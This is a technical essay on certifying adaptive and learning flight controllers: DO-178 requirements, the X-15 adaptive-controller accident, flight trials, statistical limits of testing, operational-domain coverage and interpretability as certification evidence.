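Jacklin condensed the previous edition of the standard, DO-178B, into 25 items and marked the ones that he thought adaptive software would make harder. There were six:

- defining the performance requirements
- defining the software requirements, including the derived ones
- writing the verification plan
- writing the test cases and procedures
- preparing the overall plan for software certification
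- collecting life-cycle data, the records of how the team developed the software

He attributes the last two partly to the other four and partly to the lack of established methods for designing and testing adaptive systems. The records are poor because designers usually tune a controller in simulation until it works and do not write down what failed. Under DO-178B, designers should define the tests before they write any code.

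The list reflects one engineer's judgement. Wilkinson and colleagues examined the objectives of DO-178B and DO-178C in more detail and judged some items more harshly.

| Task | Jacklin | Wilkinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Writing requirements | Harder | Harder |
| Writing test cases and procedures | Harder | Harder |
| Tracing requirements to code | No harder | Harder |
| Qualifying software tools | No harder | Harder |
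| Measuring structural coverage | Not listed separately | Existing measures insufficient |
| Coding standards | No harder | Perhaps no harder |
| Producing the executable code | No harder | No harder |

The disagreement about traceability probably comes from different standards of success. It is easy to write a document that links a requirement for adaptation to the lines of code that update a gain. Wilkinson and colleagues ask whether the links account for everything the controller may come to do and rule out anything unintended. Their answer is more convincing because this test is closer to the purpose of traceability.

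### The NASA and Honeywell study

In the work by Wilkinson and colleagues, a team at NASA's Langley Research Center first surveyed adaptive methods, and a team at the engineering company Honeywell then tried to fit DO-178 to them. The Honeywell team soon decided that adaptive systems were too varied to judge as a single group. Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues had taken a similar view in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (2015), a survey for NASA by the companies Rockwell Collins and Smart Information Flow Technologies. They sorted the adaptive and intelligent algorithms proposed for civil aviation into types and identified the certification gaps for each type.

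How hard a learning controller is to verify depends heavily on the type of algorithm. The Honeywell team left out gain scheduling because the usual methods can already verify it. It also left out genetic algorithms, which produce new solutions by random mutation and selection, and programs that modify their own code, because both looked extremely difficult to model.

The team chose a flight controller that compares the aircraft's response with an expected response and calculates new parameters from the difference. The controller applies them only when triggered by, for example, a pilot's command, a failure, or a signal from the system that monitors the aircraft's health. Its configuration is otherwise fixed. The team also assumed that the parameters would stay within ranges known to keep the aircraft stable and controllable. A controller that adapts continuously and without such limits would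 be harder to approve.

For this controller, the team set five safety objectives:

- **Stability and convergence in design.** Engineers prove, under stated assumptions, that the learning is stable and settles on a solution.
- **Stability and convergence in flight.** Monitors check that the learning is still behaving and that the assumptions still hold.
- **Control only when appropriate.** The adaptive part takes over only under defined conditions.
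- **Safe switching.** Turning adaptation on or off must not jolt the aircraft, so the software fades from one set of commands to the other.
- **No learning from noise.** The controller ignores errors too small to be informative, and so does not drift away from a good solution.

The last objective addresses the drift and bursting that troubled early adaptive controllers. For safe switching, the team also suggests letting the controller learn before it is needed, so that nobody has to shake the aircraft to get useful data. This approach is limited because whatever the controller learns before a wing is damaged describes the undamaged aircraft.

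The study's main finding is that the problem lies mostly in the requirements, which DO-178C assumes are already correct and complete. If engineers could write such requirements for an adaptive controller in mathematical form, they could verify much of the software by analysis instead of testing. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore believe that adaptive systems can fit within the existing regulations without major change.

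That is more optimistic than their evidence warrants. They recommended trying the method on a real adaptive system but did not do so themselves. They could not decide whether some of the objectives were harder to meet, and some of the analysis tools they needed were not available. They also write that engineers keep discovering new requirements during development and that there is no known reliable rule for deciding when the set of requirements is complete, which is a serious gap if completeness is the main problem.

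### Two missing techniques

Wilkinson and colleagues say that engineers would need two techniques to make verification manageable, and that neither was known. One would divide the learned states into equivalence classes.

Testers already group ordinary inputs that the software should treat alike, and test a few from each group. If software limits nose-down commands below 500 feet, it should treat 100 feet and 300 feet alike, so the tester checks a few heights below 500 feet, a few above it, and 500 feet itself. To do the same for an adaptive controller, testers would have to divide the possible sets of learned parameters into a finite number of regions, so that a result for one set holds for all the others in its region.

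With a single gain, an engineer can draw the boundaries between stable and unstable values. In the worked example with a 0.2-second delay, the loop is stable for fixed gains between 1 and about 7.2 and unstable outside that range. But the boundaries depend on the plant. If damage raised a from 1 to 4, a gain of 2.41 that had been stable would become unstable. To draw the boundaries, the engineer has to know how the aircraft behaves, but the controller is adapting because nobody knows that exactly. With thousands of weights, there may also be no simple boundary to draw.

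Jacklin describes a cruder approach, in which engineers round continuous quantities to a coarse grid so that a computer can search every combination. The search is exhaustive only if the rounding is a fair approximation, because if the grid is too coarse, the search can miss a dangerous state between two grid points.

The other missing technique is a coverage measure for learned states. Structural coverage cannot provide this, because adaptation can make a safe controller unsafe without running any new code. Engineers would need to know how much of the range of possible learned states they had checked, by testing or analysis, and where the gaps were.

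Later research has addressed only part of this problem. Dmitriev and colleagues cite several proposed coverage measures for neural networks, but judged in 2022 that new methods of this kind were often still in their infancy. A coverage measure for a fixed network would also show only how thoroughly the test inputs exercise one set of weights, not how many of the sets of weights the network might later learn had been tested as thoroughly. Dmitriev and colleagues left systems that learn in operation to future work.

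### The argument that adaptive software needs no special treatment

Some developers argue that they can use their existing methods to satisfy every guideline in DO-178B, even for adaptive software. Jacklin reports this view, citing a talk that V. Santhanam gave at a NASA and FAA software conference in 2005.

*A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* (Rushby, 2008) starts from the fact that adaptive systems are implemented in software, so any approval has to deal with the rules for software. The learning rule in the worked example, k′ = gex, takes only a few lines of code. An engineer can write it as a requirement, trace it to the code, and test that the computer multiplies the right numbers. The rule always produces the same result from the same starting gain and measurements. The gain changes in flight, but so does almost every variable in an ordinary program, and nobody treats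 those changes as a new version of the software.

Engineers can sometimes verify how an adaptive controller behaves, which goes well beyond checking that its code matches the equations. Tiwari (2010), in *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, formally verified a controller that adapts by following a reference model. Tiwari wrote the assumptions and guarantees as templates, which are formulas with some constants left blank. A computer algebra tool then looked for constants that would make the guarantee hold in every case the assumptions allow.

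Jacklin's reply to the developers is mostly practical. He agrees that a company could produce all the required documents for an adaptive controller, but DO-178B has no measure of whether they are good enough. The FAA and the engineering representative who works with it on the project have to judge that, and they had no approved adaptive flight controller to use as a comparison. This makes approval difficult, but any new technology would have the same problem, and a few successful projects could fix it.

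*Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software* (Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues, 2007) compares the code of a neural network to an interpreter, a program that carries out whatever rules it receives. Here the rules are the ones the network has learned. A developer could build the interpreter to level A and prove that it executes those rules perfectly, and still not know what the aircraft would do. The evidence would show that the team had implemented the network correctly, but not that its behaviour was acceptable. The paper even suggests defining adaptive systems as those for which conventional safety arguments could be misleading.

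The controller that Rohrs and colleagues simulated is a good test of the two positions. Even if a programmer had implemented its learning rule without error and traced every line of the code, the two unmodelled lags would still have made it unstable.

The requirement was wrong, so the fault lies with the system engineers rather than the software. Ordinary software can also be written to a wrong requirement, but system engineers have well-tried ways to check a fixed control law before they hand it over, such as calculating its gain and phase margins at each flight condition. For a learning rule, they have to show that every gain it could produce is safe on every aircraft it might control. Tiwari's verification shows that this is sometimes possible under stated assumptions, but someone then has to show that the real aircraft satisfies them.

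The argument succeeds for the code, but the hardest question is still about the requirements, as Wilkinson and colleagues said, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. The argument also works much better for a learning rule that adjusts one readable gain than for one that adjusts a large network, because an engineer could specify the network's learning rule exactly and still be unable to interpret anything it produced.

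### Why damage is the hardest case to specify

Adaptive control is most often meant to keep a damaged aircraft flying, and this is the job for which requirements are hardest to write. Alexander and colleagues divide an aircraft's possible behaviour into normal, abnormal but safe, and unsafe. They assume that a conventional controller can handle normal flight and that the main value of adaptation is to make some of the unsafe region safe.

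In normal flight, and in abnormal conditions that a conventional controller can manage, engineers can run the two controllers side by side and require the adaptive one to do about as well. When conditions are too severe for the conventional controller, they have no such standard to specify. They have to invent damage hypotheses, such as the loss of part of a wing, and simulate them. Alexander and colleagues had no established way to choose these cases or check that they were realistic, and asked NASA for guidance.

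It is unclear what the specification should require. An intact aircraft must damp its quick oscillations heavily, but an aircraft that has lost half its tail may be unable to do so under any controller. "Land safely if possible" is a reasonable aim, but engineers cannot test it without specifying which damage still allows a safe landing. Jacklin notes that damage can also invalidate the stability proofs, because they rely on equations for the aircraft at each flight condition and damage can change those equations.

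By contrast, Jacklin describes an autopilot on Cirrus light aircraft that levels the wings when the pilot presses a button, even from 75 degrees of roll and 50 degrees of pitch. Such an upset is dangerous, but the aircraft is intact, so engineers can specify where the recovery starts and where it should end. The regulator could approve the function as an aid to the pilot.

The specification must also define when the adaptive controller should take over. The controller in the Honeywell study starts only when triggered, but Rushby considers an automatic switch to a controller for damaged aircraft "impossible to certify" and thinks pilots would never use a manual switch. Leaving adaptation on all the time removes the need for a switch, but it lets the learning rule change the controller on every flight, even when the aircraft is undamaged. Jacklin points out that a controller with enough freedom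 to rescue a damaged aircraft could also make an undamaged one impossible to fly.

Because damage that only adaptation could handle is rare, an adaptive controller improves safety only if its learning is extremely reliable. Suppose such damage happens once in 100 million flight hours and the controller saves half of the damaged aircraft. It then saves one aircraft every 200 million hours. If it destroyed a healthy aircraft more often than that, passengers would be safer without it. Even if it destroyed them at exactly that rate, it would not be approved, because one loss in 200 million hours is five times the tolerable rate for a catastrophic failure.

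Developers can make certification easier by narrowing the performance requirements. Jacklin observes that more specific requirements leave the controller less to do and allow a more definite verification plan. For example, a developer might promise only that the aircraft will stay controllable after losing up to 30 per cent of its elevator's effect. Engineers can simulate that and set a pass mark. But they could probably also handle it with a fixed controller or a few extra gain schedules, which would be much easier to certify. Adaptation has the clearest advantage when the damage is of a kind that nobody thought to include in the requirements.

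## How much can flight trials, testing and service experience show?

Since nobody can write requirements for every kind of damage, a developer might instead fly the adaptive controller and see how often it fails. Engineers have flown such controllers since the late 1950s. Most of the flights went well, though one killed the pilot. However, the trials have been far too short to demonstrate the low failure rates that aviation rules require.

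### The X-15's adaptive controller

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and the average flight lasted about 12 minutes after release. The X-15's control surfaces had a strong effect in dense air and almost none at the top of a high flight, so no single set of controller gains suited the whole flight. One of the three X-15s therefore had an adaptive controller, the MH-96.

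NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the controller raised its gain until the loop just began to oscillate, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. This was meant to hold the gain near its critical value, above which oscillations grow. The designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data, and the aircraft responded in nearly the same way at very different speeds and altitudes. For flights outside the atmosphere, NASA judged the adaptive controller better than the fixed-gain controllers in the other two X-15s, partly because it damped unwanted motion earlier during re-entry.

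The method works only if the controller can detect the oscillation. On a ground simulator with real hardware, slack in the control linkages hid small movements, so the gain rose above the critical value and the pilot's controls shook. Engineers largely cured the shaking, but a related problem appeared in flight. When a command required the actuators to move faster than they could, large slow signals saturated the electronics and hid the oscillation, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. The X-15 also used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so a saturated pitch axis could leave them unable to move for roll control. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll, in one case after a fairly modest pitch command.

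### The accident of November 1967

Major Michael Adams flew this X-15 on its 65th flight, on 15 November 1967. Barshi, Statler and Orr report in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* that one minute after release, an electric motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The experiment had flown before at lower altitudes without trouble, according to NASA (2015), and nobody had tested the motor for the thin air higher up.

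Warning lights came on, the pitch and roll dampers disengaged, and the nose slowly drifted away from the direction of flight. Adams was using an attitude display with two modes, and the evidence suggests he later reacted as if it were in the other mode. Ground controllers kept telling him he was in good shape. The aircraft then went into a spin and, after three turns, came out of it into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the adaptive controller began driving the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate, and 17 seconds after that the aircraft started to break up.

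Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the accident board found that technical problems had added to the pilot's workload and that vertigo had contributed to the accident. The board recommended a heading display in the control room and medical screening of future X-15 pilots for vertigo. Barshi and colleagues consider the vertigo explanation speculative, and found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. They conclude that the arcing started the accident and that the adaptive controller's oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They also think Adams would very likely have survived if ground control had ended the mission at the first clear signs of trouble, and that switching off the adaptive controller would probably have prevented the oscillation.

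Rushby blames adaptive control for the X-15 accident. That explanation fits the break-up better than the spin, which had several causes. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the accident the first and only loss of a crew on an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight controller.

Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain, but they considered this harmless on its own. The later NASA review explained the oscillation with describing-function analysis, which predates modern computers and approximates how a nonlinear loop will oscillate. Orr, one of the reviewers, told NASA that designers who relied only on simulation might not have found the problem.

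### Later flight trials

In the mid-2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 with a neural network that learned in flight. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe a test that simulated a jammed tail surface. Pilots flew in formation with and without adaptation. The network generally improved the response in pitch, but it also made the aircraft prone to pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections come late and make the swings bigger. Nguyen lists these oscillations among the unpredictable effects of combining a person with an adaptive controller. Pilots also adapt, so a test without a pilot would miss the problem. The pilot could switch back to the conventional controller as a safeguard.

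NASA tested L1 adaptive control on AirSTAR's remotely piloted jet, a 5.5 per cent scale model of an airliner. *Flight Test of an L1 Adaptive Controller on the NASA AirSTAR Flight Test Vehicle* (Gregory, Xargay and colleagues, 2010) reports that the pilot could still fly the aircraft after the researchers had artificially reduced its stability. Because nobody was aboard, they could try conditions too dangerous for a crew. But if Ortega and Panteley are right that L1 controllers succeed because of the fixed PI controller inside them, the flights do not show that adaptation helped. Showing that would require flying the equivalent PI controller through the same conditions.

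The NASA test pilot Less describes trials on a full-scale F/A-18 of adaptive control meant to handle structural damage and failed control surfaces. In 2013 NASA used an F/A-18 again, this time to test the adaptive part of the controller for its Space Launch System rocket. The adaptive part makes the rocket's conventional fixed-gain controller respond more strongly when the tracking error is excessive and less strongly when it detects unwanted oscillation. Software made the aircraft respond in pitch like the rocket, and the aircraft flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories. On some flights, the engineers amplified a vibration of the airframe until it made the control loop unstable, and the adaptive part suppressed the vibration. The adaptive part also worked as intended when the rocket first launched, without a crew, in November 2022.

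DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced in 2024 that learned AI agents had controlled the X-62A, a modified F-16, on 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The tests included dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over, but did not need to during the dogfights. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. In May and June 2025, the companies Saab and Helsing tested a learned combat agent on three flights of a Gripen E fighter, also with a pilot aboard.

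### Learning from scratch on a Cessna Citation

*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes flight trials in unusual detail, including the failures. Researchers from the German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology flew a controller that began each trial with no model of the aircraft, a Cessna Citation business jet. For about 20 seconds, the controller moved the control surfaces in a preset pattern, varied enough that it could estimate a local linear model from the aircraft's response by least squares. It then used reinforcement learning to estimate the future penalty for tracking errors and chose commands to reduce that penalty. At first the researchers froze the controller's parameters after training, but from August 2023 they usually let it learn throughout the trial.

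The controller was flown in 36 trials between November 2022 and December 2023, and seven were marked as failing the specifications. In two of these, the controller learned a model with the wrong signs, and in one of those two it gave inverted commands. Two more failures came when the crew extended the flaps to 40 degrees while the controller was learning, although it handled 15 degrees and the landing gear. The first successful trial lasted 100 seconds, and 36 trials of that length would total one hour.

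The safeguards were conventional. An experimental fly-by-wire system, already certified for this aircraft, moved the control surfaces, and engineers watched live data from the controller. The team skipped a planned real-time simulation with the flight hardware because the aircraft model was not available in the right form. It also left four of its 15 specifications untested: behaviour in turbulence, quality of response, handling qualities and tolerance of engine failure. The flights show that the controller can learn to fly a healthy aircraft in a narrow range of conditions, which is a necessary first step towards its purpose of coping with faults.

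None of these trials counts as service experience with airliners. Nguyen reported that nobody had certified any adaptive flight control software for commercial airspace as of January 2018.

### Three billion hours

Testing alone cannot establish the failure rates that aviation requires. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) show why.

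Suppose a controller fails at random at a constant rate of p per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e⁻ᵖⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than p, testers need enough failure-free hours that a controller with rate p would have had only a 5 per cent chance of getting through them. Setting e⁻ᵖⁿ to 0.05 gives

n = ln 20 / p ≈ 3/p

To show a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, the test must last 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours.

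The same fleet could demonstrate the rate for hazardous failures, one in 10 million, in ten years, and the rate for major failures, one in 100,000, in about five weeks. Testing is therefore useful evidence for functions whose failure would be less severe. Before the X-15 accident, the adaptive controller had flown 64 times without losing the aircraft. At 95 per cent confidence, that record was compatible with a loss rate as high as 4.6 per cent of flights. The two brief losses of roll control were better evidence of the controller's risk than the 64 safe landings.

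Simulated hours are much easier to accumulate. A thousand computers, each running a thousand times faster than real time, could simulate 3 billion hours in 125 days. But the result would apply only to the simulated aircraft, and a simulation can leave out hazards such as the arcing motor on the X-15. If an omitted hazard defeats the controller once in 10 million hours, the real failure rate is at least a hundred times too high, and running the same simulation for longer will not reveal it.

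Engineers can use simulation more efficiently by searching for failures. Konatala and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find the combination of modelling errors that made the Citation's tracking worst, then retuned the learning settings for that case. They varied quantities such as inertia and control effectiveness by at most 10 per cent, which is small compared with the changes serious damage would cause. Such a search also can't provide a failure rate, because the algorithm is designed to find bad conditions and nobody knows how often they would occur.

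### How far prior evidence helps

Testers usually know something about a controller's failure rate before testing it, and Bayesian methods let them combine this prior belief with the test results. The answer depends on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that if every failure rate seems equally likely beforehand, t hours without a failure leave only an even chance of getting through another t hours.

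Conservative Bayesian methods ask the assessor for only one or two beliefs and then assume the worst prior that fits them. Suppose the assessor believes, with probability θ, that a controller has no dangerous faults at all, and says nothing about how often it would fail otherwise. To test the claim that the rate is at most p, the worst case is a faulty controller that fails only slightly more often than p, because testing is least likely to expose it. After n hours without a failure, the odds that the claim is true are at least

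θ/(1 − θ) × eᵖⁿ

A 95 per cent probability means odds of 19 to 1. For a rate of one in a billion, these odds give the following requirements.

| Prior probability of no dangerous faults | Failure-free hours needed | Years for 1,000 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 billion | 1,700 |
| 50% | 2.9 billion | 980 |
| 80% | 1.6 billion | 520 |
| 90% | 0.75 billion | 250 |
| 94% | 0.19 billion | 64 |
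| 95% | none | none |

Strong prior evidence can greatly reduce the number of test hours needed, but the number remains impractical unless that evidence is already almost conclusive. A thousand hours of flight testing would raise a 90 per cent belief to only about 90.00001 per cent. For ordinary software, the prior belief comes from requirements, reviews and traceability, which is consistent with an explanation Rushby reports for why DO-178C works. A figure such as 90 per cent is much harder to justify for an opaque network with no detailed specification.

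A more modest claim is easier to support. With the same 90 per cent prior, after t hours without a failure, the chance of one in the next t hours is at most 2.6 per cent instead of 50 per cent. For the next 10t hours it is at most 7.3 per cent. *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses similar reasoning to justify gradual introduction, in which a small fleet builds up the failure-free hours needed to justify a larger one. This is sensible for a new product, but a 2.6 per cent chance of an accident over the next 10,000 hours would be far too high for an airliner.

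### When earlier hours count

All these calculations treat the test hours as trials of one controller under the conditions it will meet later. Learning weakens that assumption.

If a developer retrains a learned controller, the earlier hours count only to the extent that the old and new versions are alike in the ways that affect safety. Suppose each retraining has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a dangerous fault. Ten retrainings would lower confidence that the controller has no such fault from 90 per cent to about 81 per cent, and the hours needed to support the one-in-a-billion claim would roughly double, from 0.75 to 1.5 billion. A developer who can show that an update leaves most behaviour unchanged can keep more of the earlier evidence, but this is hard to show for a network because retraining can change every weight at once. The X-62A has the same problem because its software changed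 so much between flights.

A learning controller keeps changing its gains, so it never accumulates many hours with any one set. Its developer could test the learning rule and treat the learned gains as part of the operating conditions. Every hour would then count as evidence about the rule, provided that the gains and conditions in later service resemble those in the test.

Parameter drift can make a failure rate estimated from service hours badly wrong. In the earlier example with a small constant disturbance, the gain rose for nine days of operation before the loop became unstable. Suppose 1,000 aircraft had that controller, kept their gains from one flight to the next, and had each flown for a total of eight days. They would have 192,000 hours without a failure. If the failure rate were constant, we could be 95 per cent confident that it was no more than one in 64,000 hours. But if their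 disturbances were similar, nearly all of them would fail within about another day of flying, because the failure rate depends on how long each controller has been learning. Resetting the gains before each flight would prevent this failure and make the hours comparable, but the controller would lose what it had learned.

### Statistical certification

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose sampling a network's inputs instead of accumulating hours. A regulator would first fix an acceptable failure probability and the inputs it applies to. The developer would then estimate the network's failure probability with two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA, which don't require access to its weights.

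RoMA takes one input that the network classifies correctly and makes many copies of it, each with small random changes. For each copy, it records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, possibly after a transformation, RoMA uses that distribution to estimate how often the confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a chosen threshold. gRoMA repeats this for randomly chosen inputs and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate a limit on how far this average is likely to be from the true average.

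RoMA's estimates were within 1 per cent of the exact answer on collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, which were small enough for researchers to calculate that answer. The estimates took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. This is an advantage for large networks, which exact methods cannot handle.

The method is much less convincing for very rare failures. On a normal curve, a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the mean, while a sample of 1,000 scores seldom reaches much beyond three. The test for normality therefore provides almost no evidence about the tail of the curve, where these failures lie. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow a normal distribution. Hoeffding's inequality also requires many sampled inputs. At 95 per cent confidence, it needs about 15,000 for a margin of one percentage point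 and would need about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ for a margin of one in a billion.

RoMA is also hard to apply to controllers because it tests one answer at a time, and a controller's output affects its next input. The X-15's final oscillation was a sequence of commands, and a classifier test might have found no fault in any single one. To certify a controller statistically, engineers would have to sample whole flights, including the learned state at the start of each, and they would again need to know how often each kind of flight occurs.

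### Covering the operational domain

Engineers can also measure which conditions they have tested. Europe's aviation regulator asks developers to show that their tests of a machine-learning system cover its whole operational domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how to measure this coverage. Engineers divide each quantity that describes the domain into bins and list every combination of bins. A combination is covered if at least one test falls within it.

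One example is a system that advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Relative altitude has 100 bins, time to closest approach has 60, and each aircraft's vertical speed has 32. The system's previous advice has nine possible values, which brings the total to about 55 million combinations. Researchers reduced this to 192,000 by assuming the other aircraft flies level and leaving out the previous advice.

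They then removed combinations they considered harmless. With ten seconds left, for example, an aircraft climbing at its maximum of 3,200 feet per minute can close a 533-foot gap. Any starting separation above 633 feet is safe, since the two aircraft would still be more than 100 feet apart. This left 76,416 combinations. Nearly 2 million rows of existing simulation data covered only 2,001 of them, or 2.6 per cent. Nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, and the useful result is the list of combinations they missed.

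Some of the reductions are open to question. Stefani and colleagues remove encounters in which the two aircraft are already moving apart vertically, but a faulty system could tell the pilot to reverse direction, and engineers would need to test those encounters to find out. The previous advice also matters because it is the system's memory. The equivalent in an adaptive controller is the learned state, which testers could not reasonably leave out, even though including it would make the number of combinations unmanageable.

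The researchers say coverage is necessary but not sufficient, since one test in a bin does not show that the system behaves correctly throughout it. The tests may also include some conditions too often and others too rarely, which can distort any estimate of a failure rate. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, compare the data with a target distribution for each quantity. The simulated encounters reached about 90 per cent of the altitude bins, but most were within 500 feet of the other aircraft, a much narrower spread than the target distribution. The altitude data failed the comparison on one of the two main measures.

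That verdict is only as reliable as the target, which the researchers chose by expert judgement because they had no suitable operational data. They also checked each quantity separately and assumed the data sets were independent. Data can match the target for altitude and for vertical speed and still include no aircraft that is both close and descending fast.

The list of quantities may be incomplete. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that experts often miss conditions, especially how conditions depend on each other. Their method builds the domain from recorded data. It places a bell-shaped function around each recorded condition, combines the functions, and counts a new condition as inside the domain if the combined value is high enough. Conditions known to lie outside the domain make nearby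 functions narrower. This captures relationships that an expert might not write down, but only between quantities that someone chose to record. If developers draw their tests from the same records, coverage will look good even where there are few records, and both the records and the tests will omit any kind of damage that has never happened.

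## What would interpretability have to provide before it counted as evidence?

Engineers cannot write a complete specification for most learning controllers, and they cannot test one in flight for 3 billion hours, so some look for evidence inside the controller. If an engineer could state what the controller's parts do and predict its behaviour from that statement, the statement might serve some of the purposes of a specification. The FAA observes that conventional safety assurance assumes the designer can explain every aspect of the design, and that such explanations do not extend readily to AI.

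It is less clear what such a statement would have to look like. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* that authors use "explainability" and "interpretability" with many meanings, some of them conflicting. For certification, it makes sense to start from what a certifier does with a specification and ask what could replace the specification.

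### Five tests for an interpretation

To take the place of a specification, an interpretation must be faithful, describing what the controller computes rather than something with similar outputs, because reviewers compare the code with the specification. It must predict what the controller will do with new inputs, because testers take the expected result of each test from the specification. It must be complete enough to rule out unintended functions, because traceability shows that the software contains nothing beyond its requirements. Someone other than its author must be able to check it, because people independent of the developers do part of the work. It must also stay true after the controller adapts, because a specification describes the software that will carry passengers.

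An explanation can easily meet some of these requirements and miss the others. A printout of a network's weights is faithful and complete, but nobody can predict a command from it without running the network. The probe on RAPTOR's memory made good predictions, but only about one property.

Completeness is the hardest requirement to meet. Suppose a controller issues 50 commands a second and an interpretation correctly predicts 99.99 per cent of them. That would be an excellent result in most research on neural networks, but it leaves 18 unexplained commands in every flight hour. Most of them may be harmless, but the certifier would need other evidence to show that.

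### A readable number can be wrong

In the worked example, the gain k had a name and a known role, and the controller worked, but k settled at the wrong value. An engineer can learn from a parameter's physical name what it is for, but not whether its value is right.

For an adaptive controller, then, an engineer has to ask whether the interpretation matches the controller and whether the controller's internal model matches the aircraft. For the Citation trials, Konatala and colleagues made "explainability of learning" one of their written specifications, so that engineers could analyse the learning after each flight. Their controller's internal model consists of two tables of numbers, one for how the aircraft's motion develops and one for how strongly the control surfaces act. The controller computes its commands from these tables, so reading them is a faithful way to interpret it. In two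 trials, some of the numbers had the wrong sign, so the internal model didn't match the aircraft even though the interpretation matched the controller.

An engineer who knows which way an elevator turns the nose can recognise such an error at once, which is harder to do from a network's weights. But recognising it depends on knowledge of the aircraft, which is least reliable after damage.

### What EASA asks for

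The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets 19 numbered objectives for explanations in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* and groups them by who needs the explanation.

Nine objectives serve engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. The developer has to list these people, work out what each of them needs to know, and document the methods that will provide it. EASA expects the explanations to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, reveal any bias left in the trained model, and support the "absence of unintended behaviours". The last of these is the completeness test, which EASA does not yet have a way to meet. Its example methods come mainly from image recognition. One is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affected an output. A saliency map for one picture of a runway does not predict what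 the network will do with the next picture, and it cannot rule out any behaviour. EASA also acknowledges that its process for assuring learning may not make a neural network's inner design transparent enough.

Several of the nine objectives require no insight into the network. The system must monitor whether its inputs are still inside the operational domain and how much confidence its outputs warrant. It must also record enough for investigators to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. For an adaptive controller, that record should include the learned state. An investigator could calculate a single gain from one recorded deviation and the command that followed, but could not recover thousands of weights that way.

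The other ten objectives are for the people who use the system, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. These users need explanations that are clear, relevant to the task, brief enough for the situation and available at the right time. For example, if a system can lower the landing gear by itself, EASA wants the crew to know beforehand, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft performs. In an emergency, the explanation can wait until afterwards, since reading it wouldn't help a pilot who has seconds to act.

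An explanation that helps a pilot can still be useless to a certifier. "Diverting because of thunderstorms at the destination" lets a pilot judge that decision, but it does not rule out a bad decision on another day. EASA's guidance reflects this difference. EASA expects to require explanations for developers and authorities at every level of automation, in proportion to how critical the system is, even when the aircraft is fully autonomous and has no pilot who needs explanations. EASA is basing its new AI rules on this guidance, but Konatala and colleagues note that the guidance covers only machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, which leaves out more autonomous controllers like theirs.

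### Controllers built to be readable

The most direct way to pass the five tests is to build a controller that people can read, such as a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the measurements, with a command at the end of each path. The tree is its own interpretation, so nobody has to check whether the two match, and anyone can predict a command by following the path.

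This advantage shrinks as the tree grows. A tree with 31 nodes has 16 end points, which an engineer can review in an afternoon. A tree with 9,757 nodes has 4,879. If it is well balanced, an engineer can still trace any single command through about a dozen questions, but excluding unintended functions means reviewing thousands of rules and working out what happens when the controller applies them in sequence. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises deep trees because a person cannot work through the rules behind an action, even though a computer can always list them. Researchers therefore also try to optimise small trees directly. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that trees copied from networks are not the best possible for their size.

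Another option is to make the internal model readable. Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, or SINDy, looks for a short equation that describes the plant. The engineer lists candidate terms, such as x, u, x² and xu. The software fits a coefficient to each term by least squares, deletes the terms with small coefficients, and refits the rest, repeating both steps until only a few terms remain. Given good data from the plant in the worked example, it would return x′ = x + u.

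Zolman, Lagemann and colleagues (2025), in *SINDy-RL for interpretable and efficient model-based reinforcement learning*, trained controllers mostly inside models of this kind and kept refitting the models with new data. One task was to swing up a pole that hangs from a moving cart and balance it upright. SINDy-RL needed about one hundredth as much interaction with the full simulation as a standard reinforcement learning method.

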